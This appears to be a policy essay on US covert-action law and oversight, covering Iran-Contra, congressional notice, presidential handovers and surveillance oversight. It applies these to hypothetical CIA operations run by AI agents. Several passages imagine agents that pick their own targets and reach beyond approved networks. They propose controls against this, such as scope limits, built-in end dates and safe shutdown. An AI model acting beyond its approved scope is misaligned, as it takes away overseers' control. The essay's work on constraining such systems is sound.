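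In November 1985 an airline owned by the CIA carried missiles to Iran. When the agency's deputy director, John McMahon, found out, he objected that "we can't do that without a Finding", according to testimony quoted in Cinquegrana's *Dancing in the Dark*. On 5 December Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved the shipment and told the CIA not to inform the congressional committees. The legal requirement led a senior official to object, but his objection produced only written approval after the fact. John Poindexter, then the national security adviser, later testified that he had torn up the finding.

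Reagan signed another finding in January 1986, again with an instruction not to notify Congress. Congress learned of the arms sales ten months later, after a Lebanese newspaper exposed them. Congressional committees had repeatedly asked in 1985 and 1986 whether the government was responsible for the Contras' weapons supply, but officials denied it.

Several parts of the 1991 law correspond closely to these events:

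| What happened in Iran-Contra | Rule since 1991 |
|---|---|
| White House staff ran operations themselves | Covert action by any part of the government needs a finding, not only covert action by the CIA |
| Foreign governments and private donors paid | The president must state in the finding whether outsiders will pay or take part |
| Reagan approved a shipment after it had happened | A finding cannot cover past actions |
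| Officials claimed that Reagan had approved an arms sale orally | The president must put any oral decision in writing within 48 hours |
| Reagan withheld notice for ten months | A president who gives no advance notice must explain why |

Bush vetoed the first version of these reforms in 1990. Conner, in *Intelligence Oversight*, notes that no president had vetoed an intelligence authorisation bill before, and that the bill Bush signed in August 1991 was nearly identical. One important difference was that the vetoed bill would have treated asking a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. Congress dropped this provision after Bush objected to it.

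The law remained unclear about operations that the United States merely allows. In 1994 Croatian officials asked the American ambassador whether Washington would object to Iranian arms crossing their country to Bosnia, despite a United Nations embargo. He replied that he had "no instructions", and the shipments grew. The House intelligence committee later called his reply traditional diplomacy. The Senate committee rejected that description but could not agree on whether the reply was covert action. A president could similarly let an ally's AI agents attack a shared enemy and argue that no finding was necessary.

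### Whether notice changes operations

The CIA history concludes that most administrations back down if the committees still oppose an operation after a full discussion, although this has not happened often. L. Britt Snider, who wrote the history, had worked for both the Senate committee and the CIA, so he knew the system well but may have been inclined to think it worked.

Some documented cases support him. In 1987 and 1988 the CIA tried to channel money to candidates in Haiti's elections. The Senate committee told the agency to stop, and it did, according to congressional sources in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's Aid Plan Would Have Undercut Aristide in '87-'88* (1993). The committee had no legal power to veto the programme, but it could have made the CIA's next budget harder to pass.

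Also in 1988, Reagan approved a plan to help Panamanian officers remove their country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, by force if necessary. The Senate committee voted 13 to 1 to ask him to withdraw it. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989), relaying a *New York Times* report, reported that the committee objected because the officers might kill Noriega. The administration promised the committee that it would warn Noriega if it learned that groups working with the CIA planned to assassinate him.

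This concession ended after Bush took office in 1989 and wrote to the committee that any earlier understanding no longer applied. The committee replied that it had never meant to oblige the government to warn Noriega. When a coup by Panamanian officers failed that October, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, partly blamed the committee's earlier objections and funding cuts. Its chairman, David Boren, insisted that the committee had given the administration all the money and authority it had asked for. If a committee wins a limit on an AI operation, it should have the limit written into the finding or the budget, because the next president can easily drop a promise made in a letter.

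Congress sometimes pushes for more covert action than the executive requests. In the 1980s Representative Charles Wilson got an extra $40 million for the CIA's secret war in Afghanistan, mostly for anti-aircraft guns that the agency had argued were unsuitable. In 1995 the House speaker, Newt Gingrich, secured $18 million for covert action against Iran over the Clinton administration's initial objection. Members who learn what AI agents can do may ask for more of them.

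In other cases, members of Congress knew about an activity but could do little. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials in President George W. Bush's administration told a few congressional leaders that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. Representative Jane Harman complained that members in such briefings could not take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to colleagues on their committee. Senator Jay Rockefeller objected that nobody had given him a chance to approve or disapprove.

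Representative Peter Hoekstra disagreed that members were powerless, and recalled that he had once complained to the president and got a policy changed. Unlike Harman and Rockefeller, he belonged to the president's party, which may partly explain their different experiences.

Secrecy News reported in 2009 that Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, thought neither the surveillance programme nor the CIA's interrogation programme was covert action, which would mean officials should not have restricted notice of either to the Gang of Eight. But a former CIA director, Michael Hayden, said the interrogation programme "began life as a covert action". If officials still disagree years later about which rules governed a programme, members of Congress who were told about it in confidence have little chance of enforcing those rules.

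These cases suggest that notice works best when a whole committee can discuss an operation and vote on it, as the Senate committee did over Panama. The sample is small and probably skewed, because operations that an agency dropped after a private objection are the least likely to become public.

### When an AI operation changes as it runs

Suppose a president signs a finding that lets the CIA use ten AI agents for a year to disrupt a hostile country's arms exports through one port. The agents begin by introducing errors into cargo schedules. They learn which errors work and adjust their methods, so by the sixth month the operation may be quite different from the one the committees heard about.

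The president must notify Congress of any "significant change" in an approved covert action, and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. The statute defines neither term. For an undertaking, it tells the president to consider six factors:

- significant risk of loss of life;
- expansion of existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations;
- significant spending or use of other resources;
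- a need to notify Congress under separate rules on intelligence funding;
- significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods;
- foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaked.

The president must consider these factors, but none automatically triggers notice. The statute lists no factors for a "change", though government lawyers would probably start with the same ones.

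A president can introduce a very different weapon under a predecessor's finding without signing a new one, as Reagan did in Afghanistan. In January 1980 Carter authorised the CIA to arm Afghan fighters against Soviet troops, and the agency supplied Soviet-made weapons to hide the American role. In March 1986 Reagan approved American Stinger missiles under the same finding. The CIA had at first objected, partly because the United States could no longer plausibly deny its involvement. Two days after Reagan's decision, Casey briefed only the leaders and staff directors of the intelligence committees, though the full committees had already discussed the idea for a year.

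Replacing the AI model used in an operation does not in itself change the operation, because the statute governs activities rather than tools. A software update that fixes translation errors would hardly be significant. The case for notice is much stronger if the new model can find and exploit software flaws that the old one could not, or if the CIA removes the requirement that an officer approve each intrusion. Either change could increase the risk of deaths or exposure. Deeks's proposed AI Determination would add a separate approval for a high-risk tool, but the committees would still need to know how the tool changed this operation.

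**Choosing new targets.** If the finding covers only the port, moving on to the country's railways is clearly a significant change. If it covers "arms exports", the CIA could argue that railways were included from the start. It would be harder to deny that moving on to a shipping company in a friendly country is a significant change, since an attack on it could seriously damage diplomatic relations. The president would normally have to notify the committees before the agents made a significant change of target, but an agent that chooses its own targets could enter the company's network within minutes. To comply, the CIA would have to make the agents stop before they went beyond approved targets.

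The statute sets no numerical threshold for requiring notice when an operation grows from 10 agents to 1,000, and the cost may be too low to count as significant spending. The stronger argument for notice is the risk of exposure. If each agent independently has a probability *p* of being discovered in a given month, the chance that defenders find at least one of *n* agents is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 0.1%, that chance is about 1% a month for ten agents and about 63% for a thousand. Copies of one model may leave similar traces, so their chances of discovery would not be independent. This could make the first discovery less likely than the formula gives, but defenders who found one agent could then find many others.

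The CIA could also reach a thousand agents gradually. Seven doublings would turn 10 agents into 1,280, and officials might regard each doubling as minor. They should therefore compare the current operation with what they last described to Congress, not with the previous week's version.

A president could avoid many of these disputes by stating in the finding which networks the agents may enter, what damage they may cause, how many may run at once and which decisions a person must make. Exceeding any of these limits would count as a significant change. Congress could require such limits for every covert action that uses AI agents. The committees could then check whether an operation stayed within them, although a president could still set the limits very high.

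### Proposals to tighten the notice rules

Patell and Guest argue that the three exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest replacing "a timely fashion" with a fixed period, ending the president's ability to renew restrictions after 180 days, and notifying the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action plausibly amounts to a use of force. They aim to reassure rival governments. A president who expected more members of Congress to know about a secret first strike might expect to face worse political consequences for ordering one.

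To enact the renewal proposal, Congress should delete only the president's option of sending new reasons, so that every member of the intelligence committees would see the finding within 180 days. Patell and Guest discuss striking the 180-day exception "altogether", but if Congress deleted the whole paragraph, the president would never have to reconsider a restriction.

Extending notice to more committees would partly restore the system that Congress abandoned in 1980. Well over a hundred more members would receive notice, and many of them might get only a cursory briefing. Notifying only the chairs and senior minority members of the four extra committees would add eight people at most. They could alert the other members if an AI operation came close to war.

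Requiring new approvals could slow urgent operations, since AI agents can attack or respond to an attack faster than officials can hold a meeting. Requiring notice is less of a problem, because notice needs no vote and the president can already act first in an emergency. A fixed deadline of 48 hours after an operation begins would not delay it, but would also prevent little, because an AI operation could be over by then. For planned campaigns that last months, the government has little excuse for not telling the committees in advance.

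Leaks are a more serious concern. In November 1975 the *New York Times* reported testimony about Angola the day after a closed Senate committee heard it. In September 1994 the *Los Angeles Times* (1994) described a secret effort to destabilise Haiti's military rulers in the same month that eight congressional leaders received the finding. The leak may not have come from any of the eight, since administration officials knew too. But more than 50 senators received information about the CIA's secret war in Laos over the course of the programme, which began in 1962, and none publicly disclosed it until 1971. A leak may do more damage to an AI operation, because revealing how its agents work could help defenders find all of them at once. That is a good reason to limit technical details to a few people, but members can judge an operation's aims and risks without those details.

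Presidents have resisted firmer rules for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* describes failed attempts to require notice before every operation or, in an emergency, within 48 hours of its start. In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to let the committees, rather than the president, decide when to limit briefings. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for milder changes in 2010. Even if a fixed deadline became law, a president might claim a constitutional right to ignore it, much as Bush claimed a right to wait longer than a few days.

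Tighter notice would probably reassure rivals only a little. A foreign government could read the amended law but could not see whether the president obeyed it or whether any member objected. The stronger case for these changes is domestic, because a committee that hears about an AI operation early has a better chance of stopping a bad one.

Each intelligence committee could adopt a rule that lets its two leaders, if both agree, share a restricted finding with the other members. This would not require the president's signature. The sponsors of the 1980 law intended the Gang of Eight to decide when the full committees should learn of a restricted operation, and expected the committees to write procedures for this. By 2013 the committees' rules still did not appear to include any, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president might respond to such a rule by telling the leaders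 less, but would then be withholding information that the law requires the president to provide.

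## Handing running operations to the next president

A president who signs a finding may leave office long before the operation ends. Section 3093 of the U.S. Code sets no expiry date for findings and does not address a change of president, so the CIA can continue its existing covert operations after an inauguration. The new president can stop any covert action at once, but only after learning that it exists.

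### Whether a finding lapses

Presidents have tried both letting covert action findings continue until cancelled and letting them lapse unless renewed. President Reagan's secret directive of January 1985, *Covert Action Policy Approval and Coordination Procedures* (White House, 1985), kept findings valid "until formally cancelled". Senior officials had to review every programme once a year and ask the president to agree to continue it, but the finding stayed valid if he never replied.

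After the Iran-Contra affair, Reagan issued a directive that reversed the default. The White House still reviewed each covert action yearly, but a finding now lapsed unless the president renewed it in writing within 30 days of the review or gave some other instruction. President George H. W. Bush kept this rule in *Approval and Review of Covert Action*, which the White House issued on 19 January 1993, his last full day in office. No public document appears to show whether later presidents have kept it.

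Even if they have, the rule does little at a handover because it requires only one review per calendar year. An outgoing president could finish the 2029 review in early January, and the next administration could then wait until December 2030 to hold another.

In November 1987 the congressional committees investigating Iran-Contra proposed a legal time limit on covert-action findings. According to a White House memo in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* (1987), each finding would end after a year unless the president certified that it still served the national interest. Congress adopted several of the committees' other proposals in 1991, but not this one.

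A new president can also expand an old finding by signing a memorandum of notification, which amends it. The 1985 directive barred officials from using such a memorandum to add countries or targets. The two later directives dropped that bar and allowed a memorandum to approve a change of country, as long as the finding's objectives stayed the same. Under those directives, a president could send AI agents into a second country's ports under a finding that a predecessor had signed with only the first country in mind, though Congress would have to receive notice.

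### What the new president receives

Most of the people running an operation stay because CIA officers are career staff. But many of the National Security Council staff who reviewed their work leave with the old president, and the White House's files go to the National Archives. Bush's directive required the council's executive secretary to keep the record copies of findings, with further copies going to the CIA director and a few others. A new national security adviser may therefore have to ask the agency running an operation for the document that limits it.

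The money carries over too. The federal budget year ends on 30 September, so a president who takes office in January inherits more than eight months of funding. Bush also told his budget director to include money for every live finding in the next request to Congress, so an operation kept its place in the budget unless somebody cancelled it.

The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) requires outgoing officials to prepare a detailed classified summary for the president-elect as soon as possible after the election. The summary must cover specific threats, "major military or covert operations" and pending decisions on the use of force. The Center for Presidential Transition (2024), which helps candidates prepare for office, still listed this duty in August 2024.

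The act does not define "major", so the outgoing officials decide what to leave out. It also sets no penalty for a summary that is late or lacks detail. In December 2020 President-elect Biden complained that the Defense Department's political leaders were withholding information from his team, which they denied.

### Four inherited operations

| Operation | What the new president heard | What stopping would have meant | Result | Evidence |
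|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Cuba, Eisenhower to Kennedy, 1961 | CIA briefings, and Eisenhower's advice to speed up | Disbanding an angry exile force | Grew, then failed | Declassified records |
| Arms for Afghan rebels, Carter to Reagan, 1981 | Apparently not public | Leaving the rebels to other suppliers | Grew about twentyfold by 1987 | Some declassified records; costs from press reports and histories |
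| Sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, Bush to Obama, 2009 | A personal appeal from Bush to keep it going | Giving up a way to delay Iran without bombing | Grew | Press reports alone for who ordered it |
| Arms for Syrian rebels, Obama to Trump, 2017 | Not public | Cutting off the rebels' arms and pay | Stopped within months | Press reports, and brief public remarks by Trump and a general |

**Cuba.** Eisenhower approved a covert programme to replace Fidel Castro's government in March 1960. Ten days after Kennedy won that year's election, CIA director Allen Dulles and his head of operations, Richard Bissell, briefed him in Florida. Dulles recalled in *Memorandum from Allen Dulles to General Taylor, June 11* that they came "merely to acquaint him" with the programme, not to ask for his approval or disapproval. The National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson* reports that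 one Kennedy aide later claimed the CIA had already told Kennedy about the training of Cuban exiles during the campaign, but that the aide had attended none of the briefings.

The State Department's *Briefing papers used to brief President-elect Kennedy, November 18* describe a plan to train up to 500 men in Guatemala, followed by a landing from sea and air and, if necessary, an air assault on the Havana area. Three days before the briefing, CIA planners had noted that a landing by 1,500 to 3,000 men was "unachievable" unless the Defense Department joined. The declassified parts of the briefing papers contain no such warning. An official CIA history reproduces the planners' note, and its author asked how the same idea had become achievable by March with only 1,200 men and the CIA in charge.

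Eisenhower favoured using the exiles but left the decision to his successor, according to another volume of the CIA history. Kennedy kept Dulles on as director, so the plan's sponsor was also one of his main advisers on it. On 27 January, a government task force on Cuba listed the orders it needed from Kennedy. The first item in Willauer's *Memorandum from Ambassador Willauer to Rusk, January 27* was to formally re-establish the special group set up under Eisenhower's covert action policy. The next day, eight days into his term, Kennedy let the CIA continue and step up its activities, according to a chronology reposted by the A-Mark Foundation. The operation apparently carried over to the new administration more easily than the group meant to review it.

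Kennedy could have cancelled the invasion and came close to redesigning it. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* shows that he ordered several reassessments and rejected the first landing site because American involvement would have been too obvious. The CIA produced a new plan in four days, for a landing in the swampy Bay of Pigs. When Kennedy approved it, he was counting on a defeated force being able to escape and fight on as guerrillas. That had been part of the earlier plan, but Bissell told him on 29 March that survivors at the new site would have to be withdrawn.

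Stopping the operation also looked risky. According to the A-Mark Foundation, Bissell had warned in February that if the exiles were sent home, they would be "angry, disillusioned and aggressive" and would talk to the press. A memorandum of 16 May 1961, probably by General Maxwell Taylor, who led the inquiry into the failed invasion, records that the need to use the brigade quickly or disband it had strongly influenced Kennedy. It also records that nobody had formally reviewed the need for a paramilitary operation since March 1960.

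The exiles landed on 17 April and were beaten within three days. Taylor's group concluded that Eisenhower's administration should have cancelled the plan or turned it into a Defense Department operation before leaving office. Kennedy's government continued the secret campaign after the defeat, spending millions of dollars of CIA money on exile raids (National Security Archive, 2019).

**Afghanistan.** Reagan inherited Carter's finding on arms for the Afghan rebels and used it to support a much larger war, with spending rising from roughly $30 million a year at the start to about $630 million in 1987. Carter's officials had mostly hoped to make the occupation a burden on the Soviet Union, but Reagan's directive of March 1985 made it the goal to remove Soviet troops.

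The *New York Times* reported in June 2012 that Bush had met Obama days before the 2009 inauguration and urged him to preserve two secret programmes. One was a cyberattack on the uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Obama reportedly sped up the attack and continued it even after its code, known as Stuxnet, spread onto the open internet in 2010. Security companies have analysed the code and confirmed that it was built to damage centrifuges. The claim that Bush and Obama ordered the attack comes from unnamed officials, and the US government has never acknowledged it.

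In July 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that Trump had decided to end a CIA programme, begun under Obama in 2013, that armed rebels fighting Syrian President Bashar al-Assad. A senior general then discussed the decision at a public conference, and Trump wrote on Twitter about ending "wasteful payments" to the rebels. The *New York Times* sued for the records, but a federal appeals court held in 2020 that Trump's remarks had not declassified the programme, so the CIA could still refuse to confirm that any records existed.

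Trump had criticised aid to the rebels during his campaign, and they were losing the war because of Russian air power, so he gave up less by ending the aid than Kennedy or Obama would have by ending the operations they inherited. The other three operations each grew under the new president. Four famous cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an operation is unlikely to end at a handover unless the new president already dislikes it.

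### Disowned operations

A government may deny an operation while it is running, or a later government may repudiate it. Denial failed quickly after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960. NASA said that a weather research aircraft had strayed after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. On 7 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. Within days President Eisenhower took responsibility, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards.

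The U-2 flight of May 1960 was clandestine spying rather than covert action, but its exposure led to a restraint that survived a change of president. Eisenhower suspended flights over the Soviet Union, and Kennedy announced in his first week that he had ordered them not to resume. The restraint was also convenient, because Soviet missiles could now reach the plane and American satellites had begun to photograph the same territory.

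The government kept using cover stories after the failed denial. Less than a year later, CIA bombers painted with Cuban markings attacked Castro's airfields before the Bay of Pigs landing. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had not been told the truth and assured the organisation that Cuban defectors had flown the planes.

Successors' repudiation of past covert operations has constrained new ones even less. In 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright acknowledged that the United States had played a significant role in the 1953 coup in Iran and called the coup a setback for the country's political development. President Obama acknowledged the American role again in June 2009. If the reports about Natanz are right, he was already running a covert operation against Iran at the time.

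When Albright acknowledged the US role in Iran's 1953 coup, 47 years had passed, and she announced no new rule for later officials to follow. Kennedy's statement that U-2 flights over the Soviet Union would not resume was narrower and more useful, because it named an act the Soviets could detect. A president who disowns a predecessor's AI operation should likewise name the conduct that will stop, such as putting agents into hospital networks. Rivals would find a breach harder to detect than a plane, but officials asked to repeat the operation could at least cite the statement.

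### A handover procedure

These cases support a procedure with a full list of findings still in effect, a review by a fixed date, expiry of any finding the new president does not sign again, and records that outlast both administrations. Congress would have to write this procedure into statute, since a new president could cancel a directive before the first deadline.

The list could build on the summary that the 2004 act already requires. Congress could delete the word "major" and require an entry for every finding and amendment, and for secret military operations that need no finding. Each entry should describe the partners, the next irreversible step and the likely consequences of stopping. The agency running the operation should not write the entry alone, because in 1960 the briefing papers left out the planners' doubts. An inspector general could add dissents, and the intelligence committees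 could compare the list with the notices they had received.

The Bay of Pigs invasion began 87 days after Kennedy's inauguration, so a review due on day 90 would have come too late. A safer rule would let inherited operations continue at their existing level but forbid any irreversible step until the new president had signed the finding. The review could then finish by day 60, and unsigned findings would expire on day 90. These deadlines are a compromise, because a much shorter period would leave the decision to a half-staffed White House, which would probably approve whatever the agencies proposed.

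Expiry might not have changed any of the four operations. Kennedy issued his own written orders on Cuba in March 1961, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 31*, and Reagan and Obama would presumably have signed orders too. The rule matters more for operations too small or too old to come to a new president's attention. It would also matter for broad findings that leave most choices to an agency, such as the one on CIA cyberattacks that Trump reportedly signed in 2018. Biden would have inherited that finding, and the public does not know whether he kept it.

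A president could defeat the purpose of the renewal requirement by renewing the whole list with one signature. The statute should therefore require a separate signature and a written reason for each finding. That would be tedious, but a president should probably not run a secret operation without reading at least a page about it.

Preserving the records will require legal safeguards. Bush's directive told officials to keep the "absolute minimum number of files" on covert action, and in 1997 the CIA admitted that it had destroyed most of its files on the Iran coup. The Iran-Contra committees suggested criminal penalties for breaking the law on presidential records. Congress could also require that a sealed copy of each finding, amendment and review go to the National Archives when the president signs it, before anyone has a reason to destroy it.

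### AI assets that outlast their approval

Software built under a finding can remain after a president cancels the finding. Suppose the CIA has used AI agents to disrupt a foreign port, and the new president lets the finding expire. The agency may still have a model trained on the port's data, hidden access to its network and agents running on its computers.

The trained model is the easiest of these to keep, because the finding's expiry does not determine whether another office may use the model elsewhere. Even physical weapons can be hard to recover. The CIA supplied at least 2,000 Stinger missiles to the Afghan rebels, and in *Ghost Wars* the journalist Steve Coll reported that about 600 were still missing in 1996, despite a secret programme to buy them back. Buying back a model would achieve little, since the seller could keep a copy.

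The handover list should therefore name each model trained for a covert action, its training data and everyone who holds a copy. When the finding expires, the agency should delete the model or lock it away until the president approves a new use. An inspector could check the known copies but could never be certain that no others existed.

The agency could also keep its access to the port's network by relabelling it as intelligence collection, which would leave it ready for the next sabotage order. Keeping the access may be justified, because it could be a valuable source of intelligence and hard to regain. But the new president should make that choice explicitly, and the agency should remove any code whose only purpose is to cause damage.

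AI agents that are already running may be impossible to contact when their approval ends. Stuxnet's designers dealt with a similar problem by writing end dates into its code. The security company Symantec found that an early version was set to stop contacting its controllers on 11 January 2009, nine days before Obama's inauguration, and to stop spreading that July. Nobody outside the operation has established why the designers chose those dates. A later version was set to stop spreading in June 2012.

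Congress could require any AI agent used in a covert action to have a built-in end date. That date should be no later than the date the president's finding expires, and every copy the agent makes should carry it too. Officials could send a signed extension once the president had renewed the finding, though the message might help defenders discover the agent. The agent can shut down on its end date without receiving a message, but it will stop at the wrong time if the infected computer's clock is wrong.

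The agent also has to stop safely. If it shut down while moving a crane, it could leave a container hanging over the dock. Before deployment, the agency should test a shutdown routine in which the agent finishes or reverses what it is doing, hands back control and then switches itself off.

### Abandoned partners and exposed sources

Expiry dates could hurt people who have risked their lives for the United States. Rebels might lose their supplies mid-battle because a new president had not yet read a file. Future partners would hear about it and might refuse to help. Expiry dates could also endanger secrecy. If sabotage at a foreign port stopped exactly 90 days after an American inauguration, the port's owners could guess who was behind it.

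A statute can reduce the danger to partners by letting the agency withdraw gradually after a finding expires. The agency could have another six months to pay partners, evacuate them and recover equipment, but it could not launch new attacks. It could keep meeting its human sources for even longer, because spying doesn't depend on the finding. A president who wants to protect a partner can also renew the finding by signing it.

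Partners are not safe under the present system either. Trump cut off the Syrian rebels even though no expiry rule required it. In 1961, US officials' reluctance to disband the Cuban exiles helped send them into a battle in which more than a hundred died and Castro's forces captured over 1,100. Disbanding the exiles would have disappointed them, but far fewer people would have died.

The president could partly solve the timing problem by ending operations on different days before the deadline and giving agents different end dates, so that no single date revealed the sponsor. The full list would be dangerous, and only the president-elect and a few cleared advisers should see it. A partner approached in the last year of a presidency might still reasonably turn down a promise that could expire within months, but the next president can already break such a promise without anyone having to warn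 the partner.

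## Finding out whether the restraint is being kept

An agency can quietly ignore a restraint even if a new president leaves its wording unchanged. Someone outside the operation has to notice, and that person needs access to secret records, enough independence from the president to object, and some power to stop the activity. Because operations often outlast a presidency, this oversight has to continue when the administration changes.

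In the United States, most of this work falls to the five groups in the table. Inspectors general audit and investigate a department from inside it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and reviews counterterrorism programmes.

| Who checks | Access to secret records | Independence from the president | Power to stop the activity | Survival through a change of administration |
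|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Often good, but the executive controls many briefings and files | High, though the president's party may protect him | Only through laws and budgets | Most members stay; the chair may change |
| Inspectors general | Usually the best, within one agency | Low, because the president can dismiss them | None; they recommend | The office stays, but its head may not |
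| Courts | Whatever the government or a plaintiff brings | Very high | Strong | Judges stay |
| Privacy board | Good, for counterterrorism only | Low since 2025 | None | Terms overlap presidencies, unless the president ends them early |
| Insiders | Direct, but often only to their own part | Low; they can lose their jobs or go to prison | They can refuse to do their own work | Career staff stay; appointees leave |

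Judges do well on three of the tests, but they cannot go looking for a breach. Insiders often know first but can do little alone. A breach is therefore usually discovered when one group passes information to another, which can take years.

### The surveillance programme begun in 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The NSA also began collecting records of Americans' phone calls and internet traffic in bulk. Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*, which the inspectors general of five agencies issued in July 2009, describes how the CIA at first wrote a threat assessment to support each renewal.

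Few people who could have objected to the NSA's surveillance programme knew enough about it to do so. Four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees heard about it three weeks after it began. The presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves such surveillance in secret, learned of it in January 2002, but most of the court's other judges did not. The NSA's inspector general found out that August. Until mid-2003 John Yoo, who wrote the legal opinions supporting the programme, was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who knew it existed. Senator Jay Rockefeller recorded his concerns in a letter to the vice president in July 2003. He wrote it by hand because he could not show the matter to his staff, and he kept a copy in a sealed envelope.

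The first effective objection came from inside the executive branch. Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003 and concluded that Yoo's reasoning could not support parts of the programme. In March 2004 James Comey, standing in for the sick attorney general, John Ashcroft, refused to certify the next renewal. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, and he refused too. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with his own counsel's signature. He gave way only when Comey, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, and several others prepared to resign.

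Bush had appointed most of these officials, and in an election year he could hardly have hidden their resignations. Their refusal stopped the bulk collection of internet records for only about four months, until the surveillance court approved it under a different law in July 2004. The rest of the programme continued in secret.

That spring Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the *New York Times* from a pay phone. The newspaper held its story for more than a year at the White House's request and published it on 16 December 2005. Bush confirmed the interceptions the next day. The government investigated Tamm for years but never charged him.

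The surveillance court then took over supervision of the programme, starting with the phone records in May 2006 and adding the interceptions in January 2007. In 2008, Congress wrote much of the interception power into law in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Disclosure thus led to some legal limits on the surveillance, but also gave it a firmer legal basis than it had in secret.

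Days before Barack Obama took office as president in January 2009, the Justice Department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA had been comparing incoming phone records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the required standard of suspicion. The judge restricted the agency's searches for several months. He could do so because the court's orders had set a standard that someone could check, but nobody had reported the breach to him for nearly three years.

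The public did not see any of the court's orders on bulk phone records until June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one. The next January, a majority of the privacy board concluded that the programme lacked a valid legal basis. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion in May 2015. Congress banned the bulk collection the following month, and it ended that November, fourteen years after it began. Judges had reviewed it repeatedly during the last nine of those years, but they did so in secret and heard only from the government's lawyers.

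### Investigations after the fact

An investigation that begins after an operation ends can still establish what happened and change the law. The Church Committee is the most successful example. The Senate created it in January 1975 by 82 votes to 4, after the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. Over about fifteen months, it interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents.

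The committee could examine several presidencies at once, so neither party could easily treat the findings as an attack on its own leader. In one operation it exposed, telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of Americans' international telegrams since 1945, under six presidents. These findings led to the 1978 surveillance law, which held for about 23 years until Bush bypassed it.

The Senate intelligence committee had a harder time studying CIA detention. It began the study in March 2009, after learning that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, and its staff reviewed more than six million pages. The CIA insisted that the staff work on networked computers in a building the agency controlled. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched the committee's side of the network.

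The full study ran to more than 6,700 pages, but the public has seen only a summary of about 500, released in December 2014. A month later control of the Senate changed, and the new chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies. Several agencies complied after Donald Trump took office in 2017. One copy survives in Obama's presidential records. A court held that the study belonged to Congress, so citizens could not demand it under the Freedom of Information Act. Whoever runs the next investigation of this kind should deposit the report where neither a new president nor a new committee chair can withdraw it.

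Inspectors general have trouble getting testimony from people who have left government. They interviewed more than 200 people for their 2009 report on the warrantless surveillance programme, but Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009) lists Yoo, Ashcroft, former CIA director George Tenet and the vice president's aide David Addington among those who refused. All four had approved or designed the programme. According to a *New York Times* account in the Office of Speaker Emerita Pelosi's *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), the inspectors found that the programme had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear.

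### The fall in FBI searches for Americans' data

Oversight appears to have measurably changed behaviour in one case. Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, as long as the foreigners are abroad. When Americans write to these people, their messages are collected too. The FBI receives part of the collection and can search it for an American's name, email address or phone number.

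| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans' data | How the FBI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3.4 million | Repeated searches included |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | Repeated searches included |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Each search term counted once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term counted once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term counted once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term counted once |

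The first two figures come from *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an anonymous online article that cites a government transparency report. The single-count figure for 2022 comes from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, and the last three come from the annual statistics of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026).

Comparing 3.4 million with 7,413 would exaggerate the fall because the counting method changed. The 2021 figure was also unusually high. By the government's account, more than half of that year's searches concerned foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure. But the number still fell by about 94% between 2021 and 2022 under the old method, and by another 94% between 2022 and 2025 under the new one.

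Even the recent figures overstate the number of search terms relating to Americans. The FBI sometimes runs searches in batches, and if one of 50 terms relates to an American, it counts all 50. Of the 7,413 terms counted in 2025, ODNI estimates that 786 served mainly to protect the person named and 3,934 concerned someone the FBI was already investigating.

The decline followed years of pressure. Justice Department reviewers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016, and in 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Constitution. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces the changes that came next:

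- From 2019, FBI staff had to write down a justification for each search about an American.
- In 2021 and 2022, the FBI changed its systems to prevent accidental searches and required advance approval for sensitive ones.
- In 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for employees who repeatedly broke the rules.
- In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every such search in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days.

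The 2024 law also barred political appointees from approving certain sensitive searches and banned most searches intended only to find evidence of a crime. The inspector general credited several of these rules, including advance approval and written justifications, with reducing the number of searches, but could not measure how much each contributed. Much of the fall came before the statute, so internal rules adopted under court pressure account for a good part of it. The statute made those rules harder to drop. After Trump returned to office in 2025, the number of searches rose by about a third but stayed low.

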